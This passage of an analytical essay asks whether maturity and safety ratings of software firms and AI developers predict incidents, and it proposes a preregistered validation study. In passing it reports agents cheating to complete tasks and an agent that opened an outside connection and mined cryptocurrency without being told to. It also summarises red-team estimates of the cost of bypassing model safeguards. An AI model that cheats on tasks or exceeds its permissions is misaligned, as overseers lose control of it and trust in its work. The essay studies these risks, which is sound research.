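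Random selection is a clear improvement, but the CMMI Institute policy that governs it, *CMMI Appraisal* (2025), allows the lead appraiser to reject the first two samples. The appraiser must accept the third. In a unit with 20 projects, five of them badly run, a random sample of four has a 28% chance of missing all five. If the appraiser used these rejections to avoid bad projects, the chance of ending up with a sample that contains none would rise to 63%. There is no evidence that appraisers use the rule this way. The company also learns which projects are in the sample at least five weeks before the appraisal, so it has time to tidy them up, and it still decides which division to put forward. In its *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025), ISACA warns buyers not to accept results from unrelated locations or divisions.

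Requiring performance data limits empty paperwork because a company has to show results as well as procedures, but the company can still set itself easy targets.

The CMMI Institute can also discipline appraisers. Its *CMMI Quality* (2025) lists inflating levels, guaranteeing them in advance and knowingly accepting falsified evidence as violations, with penalties from a warning to permanent loss of certification. It doesn't report how often the institute has imposed these penalties. According to Hayes, when the institute's predecessor began certifying people to appraise levels 4 and 5, it rejected 18 of the first 84 applications it reviewed, then accepted nine of the 18 on appeal. The screening excluded some applicants, but these figures don't show that the remaining appraisers gave more accurate ratings.

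Disciplinary action has no effect on people outside the appraisal system. CMMI Institute's *False CMMI Certification* (2018) describes forged certificates in bids for contracts, usually from businesses with no CMMI credentials. Buyers can expose these forgeries by checking the public register of appraisals, but they do not always check. The head of one Indian supplier told Koch in 2004 that fewer than 10% of customers asked for proof of the company's maturity level.

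Using two auditors, as the Dutch ladder does, makes a private deal harder because both have to agree to it. Having two is not enough if one can simply leave, as Jane Smith did, so the second auditor also needs the power to block the rating or a duty to report what happened. Pairing helps less when both auditors have the same conflict of interest, for instance if both work for a firm that hopes the client will hire it again.

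None of these safeguards has been shown to make ratings better at predicting incidents. Curtis's view that appraisals were becoming more accurate is informed opinion rather than measurement. The defence agency's survey came too early to test the reforms, because most of the ratings in it must have dated from before version 1.2 or soon after. A repeat survey a few years later, covering defects as well as costs, would have been a fair test, but nobody seems to have published one.

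### Keeping the score private

Some people who know maturity models well accept that the models help companies improve and that public ratings are unreliable. They would keep the models and stop using the scores to choose suppliers. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the Defense Department promotes CMMI as a tool for internal improvement and puts little emphasis on ratings. *CMMI Update for Acquirers* (2007), a set of slides for the department's buyers, advises them to ask bidders about the particular processes their programme depends on instead of asking for maturity levels. It also advises them to check after awarding the contract that the supplier is using those processes.

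The main argument for privacy is that people are more honest when their answers can't hurt them. In the assessments that Charette and colleagues analysed, the results went only to the programme's manager, who controlled what happened to them. The team believed this made staff more open and the findings less likely to be gamed. They found process shortcomings in nine out of ten programmes. A few years later, more than half of the programmes in the defence agency's survey had a contractor claiming level 5. These were different assessments with different questions, so the contrast proves little, but it is what we would expect if people admit more in private.

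If that is right, studies of confidential ratings will make those ratings look better at predicting incidents than they would be if contracts depended on them. The Ghanaian miners who rated their own mines, for example, were answering researchers, and might have answered differently if a low score could have lost the mine a customer.

The prospect of a contract can also lead to real improvement. Curtis says that aerospace companies reached level 5 because they wanted defence work, and that the quality of software in large defence systems improved dramatically. Alberta's safety certificate can reduce a firm's insurance premiums, and lost-time injuries still fell among the firms that obtained it. A company that faces no outside pressure may never assess itself. The case for privacy is therefore stronger for companies that already want to improve than for those that would improve only to win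 business.

### AI developers and the people who assess them

AI developers are starting to face the same incentives. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes a growing industry in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay the outside evaluators who inspect them. The six companies in the White House agreement will likewise hire their own auditors. An auditor who depends on a few large clients has a reason to avoid upsetting them, though this conflict of interest is not evidence that any evaluator has softened a finding.

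Nearly two decades after it began rating companies, the Software Engineering Institute had still not settled how independent appraisers had to be. It clearly prohibited them from appraising their own work, but Hayes (2007), in *Appraisal Program Quality Report*, listed open questions, such as how much an appraiser could coach a company before becoming too involved to judge it. AI evaluators who spend months inside a developer will have to answer the same question.

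IBM Consulting has a different kind of conflict because it sponsored the group that wrote CMMI AIM's content and was also appraised in the pilot. People from other firms led the appraisals, but a company that helps write the requirements can favour those it already meets, even unintentionally. Nothing published suggests IBM did so. The sensible remedy is to try the model on companies that had no part in writing it and publish the results. SaferAI had a similar double role with G42's safety framework, though outsiders can check its scoring.

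The clearest documented change at AI companies is in their promises. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they support having the option to slow or pause development, but only if other leading developers, including those in China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

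Openly withdrawing a promise is more like a contractor letting its practices lapse after an appraisal than like gaming, because the withdrawal should lower the company's rating. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while the danger is remote. It becomes much harder to keep once a model comes near the threshold, so that is when the company has most reason to drop it. A rating that gives credit for the pledge is therefore least reliable at that point, when the rating matters most.

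The institute's overall grades, which average six domains, barely reflected the change. Of the four companies, only OpenAI's grade fell from the previous edition, and Meta's rose. The institute also judged that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice. Assessors could score a pause commitment more usefully by asking who has the authority to stop a training run, whether the company has ever delayed a release for safety reasons, and what it would have to publish if it changed the policy.

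## Whether the evidence carries over to AI developers

AI developers have much in common with the organisations in the earlier studies. They write a lot of ordinary software, so reviewing designs early should save them trouble, as it apparently did at Motorola. They also employ people who notice problems that managers may not want to hear about. If Hudson is right that accidents become rarer when bad news travels quickly, this should apply to companies that train language models as well as to oil companies.

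Developers train a language model rather than writing out what it will do. They then test it to find out how it behaves, and often learn more once people are using it. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that approving an AI agent before release does not settle how it will behave, because its behaviour also depends on its memory, the material it comes across and the other agents it works with. This is a particular problem for the upper levels of the CMM, which rely on comparing a project with many similar ones, whereas a new frontier model is useful largely because it can do things that earlier models could not.

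AI developers also face people trying to cause harm. An attacker who fails with one company's model can turn to another's, whereas repairing a valve at one refinery doesn't make an explosion at another more likely.

Only evidence from AI can show how much these differences matter. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of maturity ratings with later incidents at AI developers or at companies that use AI.

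### Simulated incidents

The closest substitute for direct evidence is a simulation. In *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, Acharya (2026) proposes a maturity model with five levels and 12 areas of governance for businesses that run many AI agents. Acharya ran 750 simulations across five business scenarios at each level. Simulated organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1.

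All the incidents in this study were simulated. The builder of such a simulation must decide beforehand, directly or indirectly, how much governance reduces incidents. Suppose a programmer gives each agent a 10% chance of causing an incident each month, and assumes that controls prevent 10% of incidents at level 1 and 95% at level 5. A business with 100 agents will then average 9 incidents a month at level 1 and 0.5 at level 5, a reduction of 94%. We can calculate this without running the simulation. If the programmer assumed instead that staff at level 5 ignore the controls, the simulation would show no benefit, and the result would look just as precise.

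Acharya reports that the differences between levels were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but in a simulation, significance mainly reflects the number of runs. More runs average out the random variation that the computer adds, so with enough of them almost any assumed difference becomes significant. The effect sizes were above 2, meaning that the averages for different levels were more than two standard deviations apart. For groups of equal size, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The relationship was much weaker in real US Air Force squadrons, where the strongest correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.39 and shrank to about −0.11 after allowing for squadron size.

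A simulation can still show what a set of assumptions implies, such as whether a register of agents helps much if nobody acts on it. To turn it into a test, researchers would have to set its incident rates using data from some real companies and then check its results against data from others.

Telukunta and colleagues accurately describe Acharya's result as simulation evidence, and Naik and colleagues describe the model as "validated by simulation only". However, someone might quote the 96.4% figure in sales material without mentioning that it came from a simulation.

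Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 publicly documented deployments of AI agents on their own maturity model. All 35 fell in the lowest band, so their ratings can't predict which had fewer incidents. The scoring rule may partly explain the low ratings, because it gives most of the weight to the weakest of four layers of governance. One layer covers interactions among many agents, which hardly anyone seems to manage yet, so good work on the other layers would not raise a score by much.

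They also studied documented failures of agents in use and found that 82% involved more than one layer. This may help engineers understand failures, but it doesn't show that mature organisations have fewer of them, because the study has no comparison with deployments that did not fail.

In October 2026, Naik and colleagues collected 1,659 records in a wide search for research on evaluating agents. The organisational maturity models they found relied on self-assessment, surveys, interviews or simulation. They found no reports of whether two assessors would reach the same level using any of the maturity or governance models they examined. They say that nobody should use their own levels, the AgentStripes, to predict incidents.

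Company surveys deserve as much caution as simulations. A survey might ask managers how mature their "responsible AI" practices are and how many AI incidents they had last year. One manager may count only leaks of customer data as incidents, while another counts every wrong answer from a chatbot. Acharya's list of common problems also includes "shadow agents", which staff run without official approval. A company with many of these may honestly report no incidents because it does not know what its agents are doing, while a company with good monitoring reports a dozen. The survey could then make maturity look useless or even harmful. Because the same person supplies both answers, it could also make maturity look better than it is, if managers proud of their programme forget its failures.

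### A grade that includes the outcome

The AI Safety Index has the advantage of covering real developers, but its overall score is less suitable for testing whether safety practices predict incidents, because it already includes outcomes. The score is the average of six domains, one of which, Current Harms, covers what the Future of Life Institute calls "demonstrated safety outcomes". Four of that domain's nine indicators are results on safety benchmarks, which the institute also used in earlier editions. Another indicator, added in July 2026, is a record of safety incidents, and it led reviewers to mark down several companies with good benchmark results.

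Anyone who compares the overall scores with incidents from before June 2026 will therefore find some agreement automatically. Even if the six domains were uncorrelated and varied equally between companies, their average would have a correlation of 1/√6, or about 0.41, with each of them. This is slightly stronger than any correlation in the Air Force study, and it would arise entirely because the score includes the outcome.

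Removing the Current Harms domain makes little difference at the top of the ranking but matters further down. xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall. It failed Current Harms, while the other two got a C-. Reviewers criticised xAI over sexualised images, including images of minors, that its Grok model reportedly generated. A rough calculation from the published letter grades gives all three companies an average between about 0.6 and 0.8 on the other five domains, and xAI may come out ahead. Its overall F therefore reflects its record of harm and its test results more than weaker practices.

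Using the grade to predict future incidents would not be circular in the same way, but any success might still be due to the past incidents included in the grade. Researchers should remove those incidents from the grade and test whether it predicts future incidents better than past incidents alone do.

The grades for Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, and Governance and Accountability are the best candidates for a separate test. The Risk Assessment grade leaves out companies' promises. The governance grade partly reflects past retaliation against whistleblowers, but retaliation is different from a safety incident.

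Information Sharing needs to be analyzed separately because open companies disclose more incidents. Existential Safety concerns disasters that have not happened, so most of its indicators cannot be compared with outcomes. One indicator, on monitoring the AI that companies use internally, could be compared with near misses inside those companies.

News of an incident can influence a company's grades even in domains that are graded separately. A reviewer who has just read about a death linked to a chatbot, for example, may grade the governance of the company that made it more harshly. SaferAI's scores are less prone to this bias because its researchers judged the text of each framework against fixed criteria.

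### Whether better-graded companies have safer models

Comparing ratings with the results of model tests is faster than comparing them with incidents, because outsiders can run the tests without waiting for a disaster. Other things being equal, a model that resists misuse in a test should contribute to fewer incidents.

The most useful comparison comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published in July 2026, after the Future of Life Institute had finished collecting evidence. It covers the safeguards that should stop models from helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and estimates the cost to an attacker of finding a reliable way past them with FAR.AI's own tools.

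| Model | Developer and its Index score | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, 2.66 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, 2.28 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind, 2.01 | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI, 0.65 | $58 |

The order matches the grades as closely as the tie for first place allows. If the grades were unrelated to safeguards, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 12. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, which is the kind of explanation proponents of maturity ratings would hope for.

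The differences in score don't match the differences in what it cost to get past the models' safeguards, however. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar scores, but getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's model cost more than 46 times as much, so the C grade they share did not mean similar protection. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks and warns that a good result does not certify a model as secure.

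Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, which again matches the order of the grades. Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google DeepMind model that Gray Swan reported on six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6%. A company-wide grade can't predict this gap between the two Google models, which is larger than the gap between Neon and OpenAI's model.

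One set of security scores contradicts the Index's grades for Alibaba and OpenAI. In F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 81.1 in July 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.5, although Alibaba Cloud failed the Index's Risk Assessment domain and OpenAI came first in it. F5, which sells security products, ranked Anthropic's models highest, in line with the grades. GPT-5.5's score had risen by 13 points since F5 last scored it, so the order of companies in such a ranking can depend on the month.

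In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first for safety and found that Gemini 3 Pro trailed other leading models, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. These results fit the Future of Life Institute's grades, but they are weaker evidence for the grades than they seem. The institute uses CAIS benchmarks in its Current Harms domain, so some agreement is guaranteed.

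Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader index of 56 models on December 1. The index combines five evaluations and rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering similar harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, though Artificial Analysis plans to add dark patterns and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) later. Several of the lawsuits listed by the Future of Life Institute concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged vulnerable users in harmful beliefs or relationships. A company could therefore do well on this index and still have many such incidents.

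Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without the separate filters a company might add to its own service. This is reasonable, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But the decision to release a model's weights can then affect the result as much as the quality of the developer's safety work. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which both have low grades, release the weights of their main models, and that business decision may explain much of any poor test results.

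The tests with published company comparisons cover only a handful of developers, so they can't settle whether maturity ratings predict fewer incidents. They also can't show how far strong safeguards reduce harm overall. Suppose ten attackers try the best-defended model, fail, and move to the weakest one, where five succeed. The stronger safeguards didn't reduce the total, because the same five attacks would have happened if the attackers had started with the weaker model. But the first company has no incidents and the second has five, which makes it look as if good practice prevented five incidents. FAR.AI similarly says that the security of the whole system depends heavily on its weakest models.

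### What incident records leave out

Testing whether ratings predict incidents requires a reliable count of incidents. The sources available so far were designed for other purposes.

| Source | What it records | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor | Events that have appeared in the news or other public reports | Anyone |
| California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | State officials, with anonymous totals for the public from 2027 |
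| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | "Serious incidents", including deaths, serious harm to health, major cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for the incidents developers must report. Loss of control of a frontier model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if this materially raises such a risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

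The EU code defines a serious incident more broadly than SB 53 and sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A suicide linked to a chatbot could count as a serious incident under the code but would probably fall outside SB 53. Combining reports from the two systems would mix very different events, and a company with more European users could look more dangerous only because more of its incidents qualified.

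Confidentiality is an even bigger obstacle to research. California's public summaries will be anonymous and combined, so nobody outside the government will be able to match an incident to a company's rating. Confidentiality is reasonable, because companies may report more fully when their reports do not become public. But officials would have to compare ratings with incidents themselves or give researchers protected access to the reports.

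None of these systems requires companies to publish exposure, so outsiders can't turn the counts into rates. The number of users would be only a rough measure of exposure, because use varies so much. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month has much less exposure than someone who talks to one for six hours a day, and an agent that can move money has more opportunities to do damage than either. Developers of open-weight models can't fully measure exposure because they don't see what happens on other people's computers.

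A developer's fame and wealth also increase its incident count, because journalists are more likely to write about a death involving ChatGPT than one involving a little-known model, and lawyers are more likely to sue a company that can pay. The Future of Life Institute lists lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots under Google DeepMind because the families argued that Google had helped create the product. Google says Character.AI is a separate company that designed and managed its own models. Counting these cases makes a large difference to Google's record.

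Openness has a similar effect. Anthropic found and announced a campaign in which, it said, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding agent against about 30 targets. Alibaba researchers described in their own paper how an agent called ROME misbehaved during training. The security company Wiz, not DeepSeek, discovered that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' conversations open to anyone. If DeepSeek had found this itself and said nothing, its record would be cleaner. A simple count makes Anthropic and Alibaba look worse for disclosures that most people would want to encourage.

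The institute's list also mixes events that have little in common. It includes two cyberattacks on AI companies, privacy complaints, lawsuits over suicides, and an alleged role for Claude in a US military strike on a school in Iran. It's hard to see what kind of safety practice a total count of these events should measure.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of documented AI incidents is rising, while the most widely used kinds of model became less transparent in 2025. The rise could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, more people are using it, or more people are looking for incidents. Without exposure data, we can't tell how much each contributes.

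### How much data a test would need

Even perfect records would not help much if incidents were very rare. Suppose researchers compare a higher-rated group of companies with a lower-rated one. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the higher-rated group has half as many incidents, and they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none.

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the square root of the observed rate has a variance of about 1/(4n) after n company-years, whatever the true rate is. A company-year is one company observed for one year. The difference between two groups of n company-years then has a variance of about 1/(2n). The 5% and 80% requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. Each group therefore needs about

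n = 7.85 / [2(√a − √b)²]

company-years, where a and b are the yearly incident rates in the two groups.

| Incidents per company per year | Company-years needed in each group | Time needed with nine companies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 25 | about 1 | less than 3 months |
| 2 and 1 | about 23 | about 5 years |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | about 460 | about 100 years |
| 0.01 and 0.005 | about 4,600 | about 1,000 years |

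A five-year study might be acceptable for moderately serious incidents, although the companies, their models and the ratings would all change during that time. For events that happen at a company once every 10 or 20 years, a study of nine companies would take a century, and it would take even longer for the events that worry people most, which are hopefully rarer.

These figures are optimistic. The calculation treats every company-year as independent evidence, but xAI in 2027 will resemble xAI in 2026 in many ways that have nothing to do with its rating. Incidents can also cluster, for instance when the same flaw harms 20 users. If clustering made the variance of the yearly counts twice what the calculation assumes, the test would need twice as many company-years.

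Collecting data for more years also doesn't add more companies. If four of nine companies were rated higher than the other five and had the four lowest incident rates, the probability of that match arising by chance would be 1 in 126. But those four might also be the ones that keep their model weights private, or the ones with the most money, and another decade of data on the same nine companies would not show which difference explained the lower rates.

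The top row of the table, near misses and minor failures, is more promising. These events may be frequent enough that random variation is no longer the main problem. The main problems would then be that companies differ from one another and don't all report the same things.

### A feasible test

A practical study would compare dated ratings only with later incidents. The AI Safety Index comes out about twice a year, so researchers could take each edition's separate grades for Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Governance and track every company's incidents over the next six months. An incident in March could affect the summer grades, but researchers would not count it as something those grades predicted. This method also handles companies whose grades change, as Meta's did when it rose from sixth place to fourth, because each six-month period is matched with the grade at its start.

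The researchers should publish their list of outcomes before the first period begins. Otherwise they could choose, perhaps without realising it, the kinds of incident that fit the ratings. A sensible list might include:

- serious harm to people, using the categories in the EU code
- actions by an AI agent that went beyond its permissions and that only a later safeguard stopped
- releases that a company had to withdraw or restrict for safety reasons
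- results of independent tests on the first major model released after the rating.

The near misses should have the same causes as the disasters they stand in for, as gas leaks do on oil platforms. A good example in AI involves Alibaba's ROME agent. According to the Future of Life Institute, it opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The company's firewall flagged the activity before the research team noticed. A count of rude chatbot replies would be a much weaker measure of the risk of losing control of an agent.

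Rejected warnings could be another useful measure, because they fit Hudson's explanation of accidents closely. OpenAI employees reportedly recommended telling the police about a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company banned the account but did not notify the police, and its chief executive later apologised. Researchers could measure how many serious warnings staff raise, how quickly someone with authority answers, and how often the company acts. They would need access inside the company. A company with many warnings might have a healthy culture or a dangerous product, so the speed and quality of the response would matter more than the number of warnings.

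Companies would also have to provide exposure figures, such as how many hours their agents ran (for unauthorised actions) and how many conversations users had (for harm to users). They could give these to an outside auditor in confidence. For near misses, aviation has a useful precedent in NASA, which since 1976 has collected confidential reports from pilots and others separately from the regulator that can punish them.

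Researchers could detect underreporting by recording who found each problem. Suppose company A reports 30 near misses and outsiders find two more, while company B reports three and outsiders find ten. Company A has the higher total, but it found 94% of its known problems itself, compared with 23% at company B. Company B probably has many more that nobody has found. People who don't know the companies' ratings should decide which events count and how serious they were.

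The main analysis would compare two forecasts of each company's incidents for each six-month period. One would use only the company's past incidents, its exposure, and whether it releases its models' weights. The other would add the rating. If the second forecast was no more accurate, the rating would have no practical value as a warning, even if highly rated companies had fewer incidents. Because there are only nine companies, the researchers should also check whether the result depends on any one of them.

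Naik and colleagues have proposed a validation study of individual agents, which they intend to preregister. It could reach a useful size much sooner than a study of frontier developers, because there are many more agents. Each agent's level would lapse when a new version came out, so the follow-up period might have to be short.

CMMI AIM could also provide a larger sample. The CMMI Institute has been recording about 4,000 ordinary appraisals a year. If a quarter of the organisations appraised in one year also received an AIM rating, and they were split fairly evenly between higher and lower levels, one year of follow-up would be enough to detect a fall in yearly incidents per company from 0.1 to 0.05. Most of these organisations would probably be small firms that use AI or build modest products with it. The result would help a hospital choose a supplier of scheduling software, but it would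 be much weaker evidence about the companies training the most powerful models.
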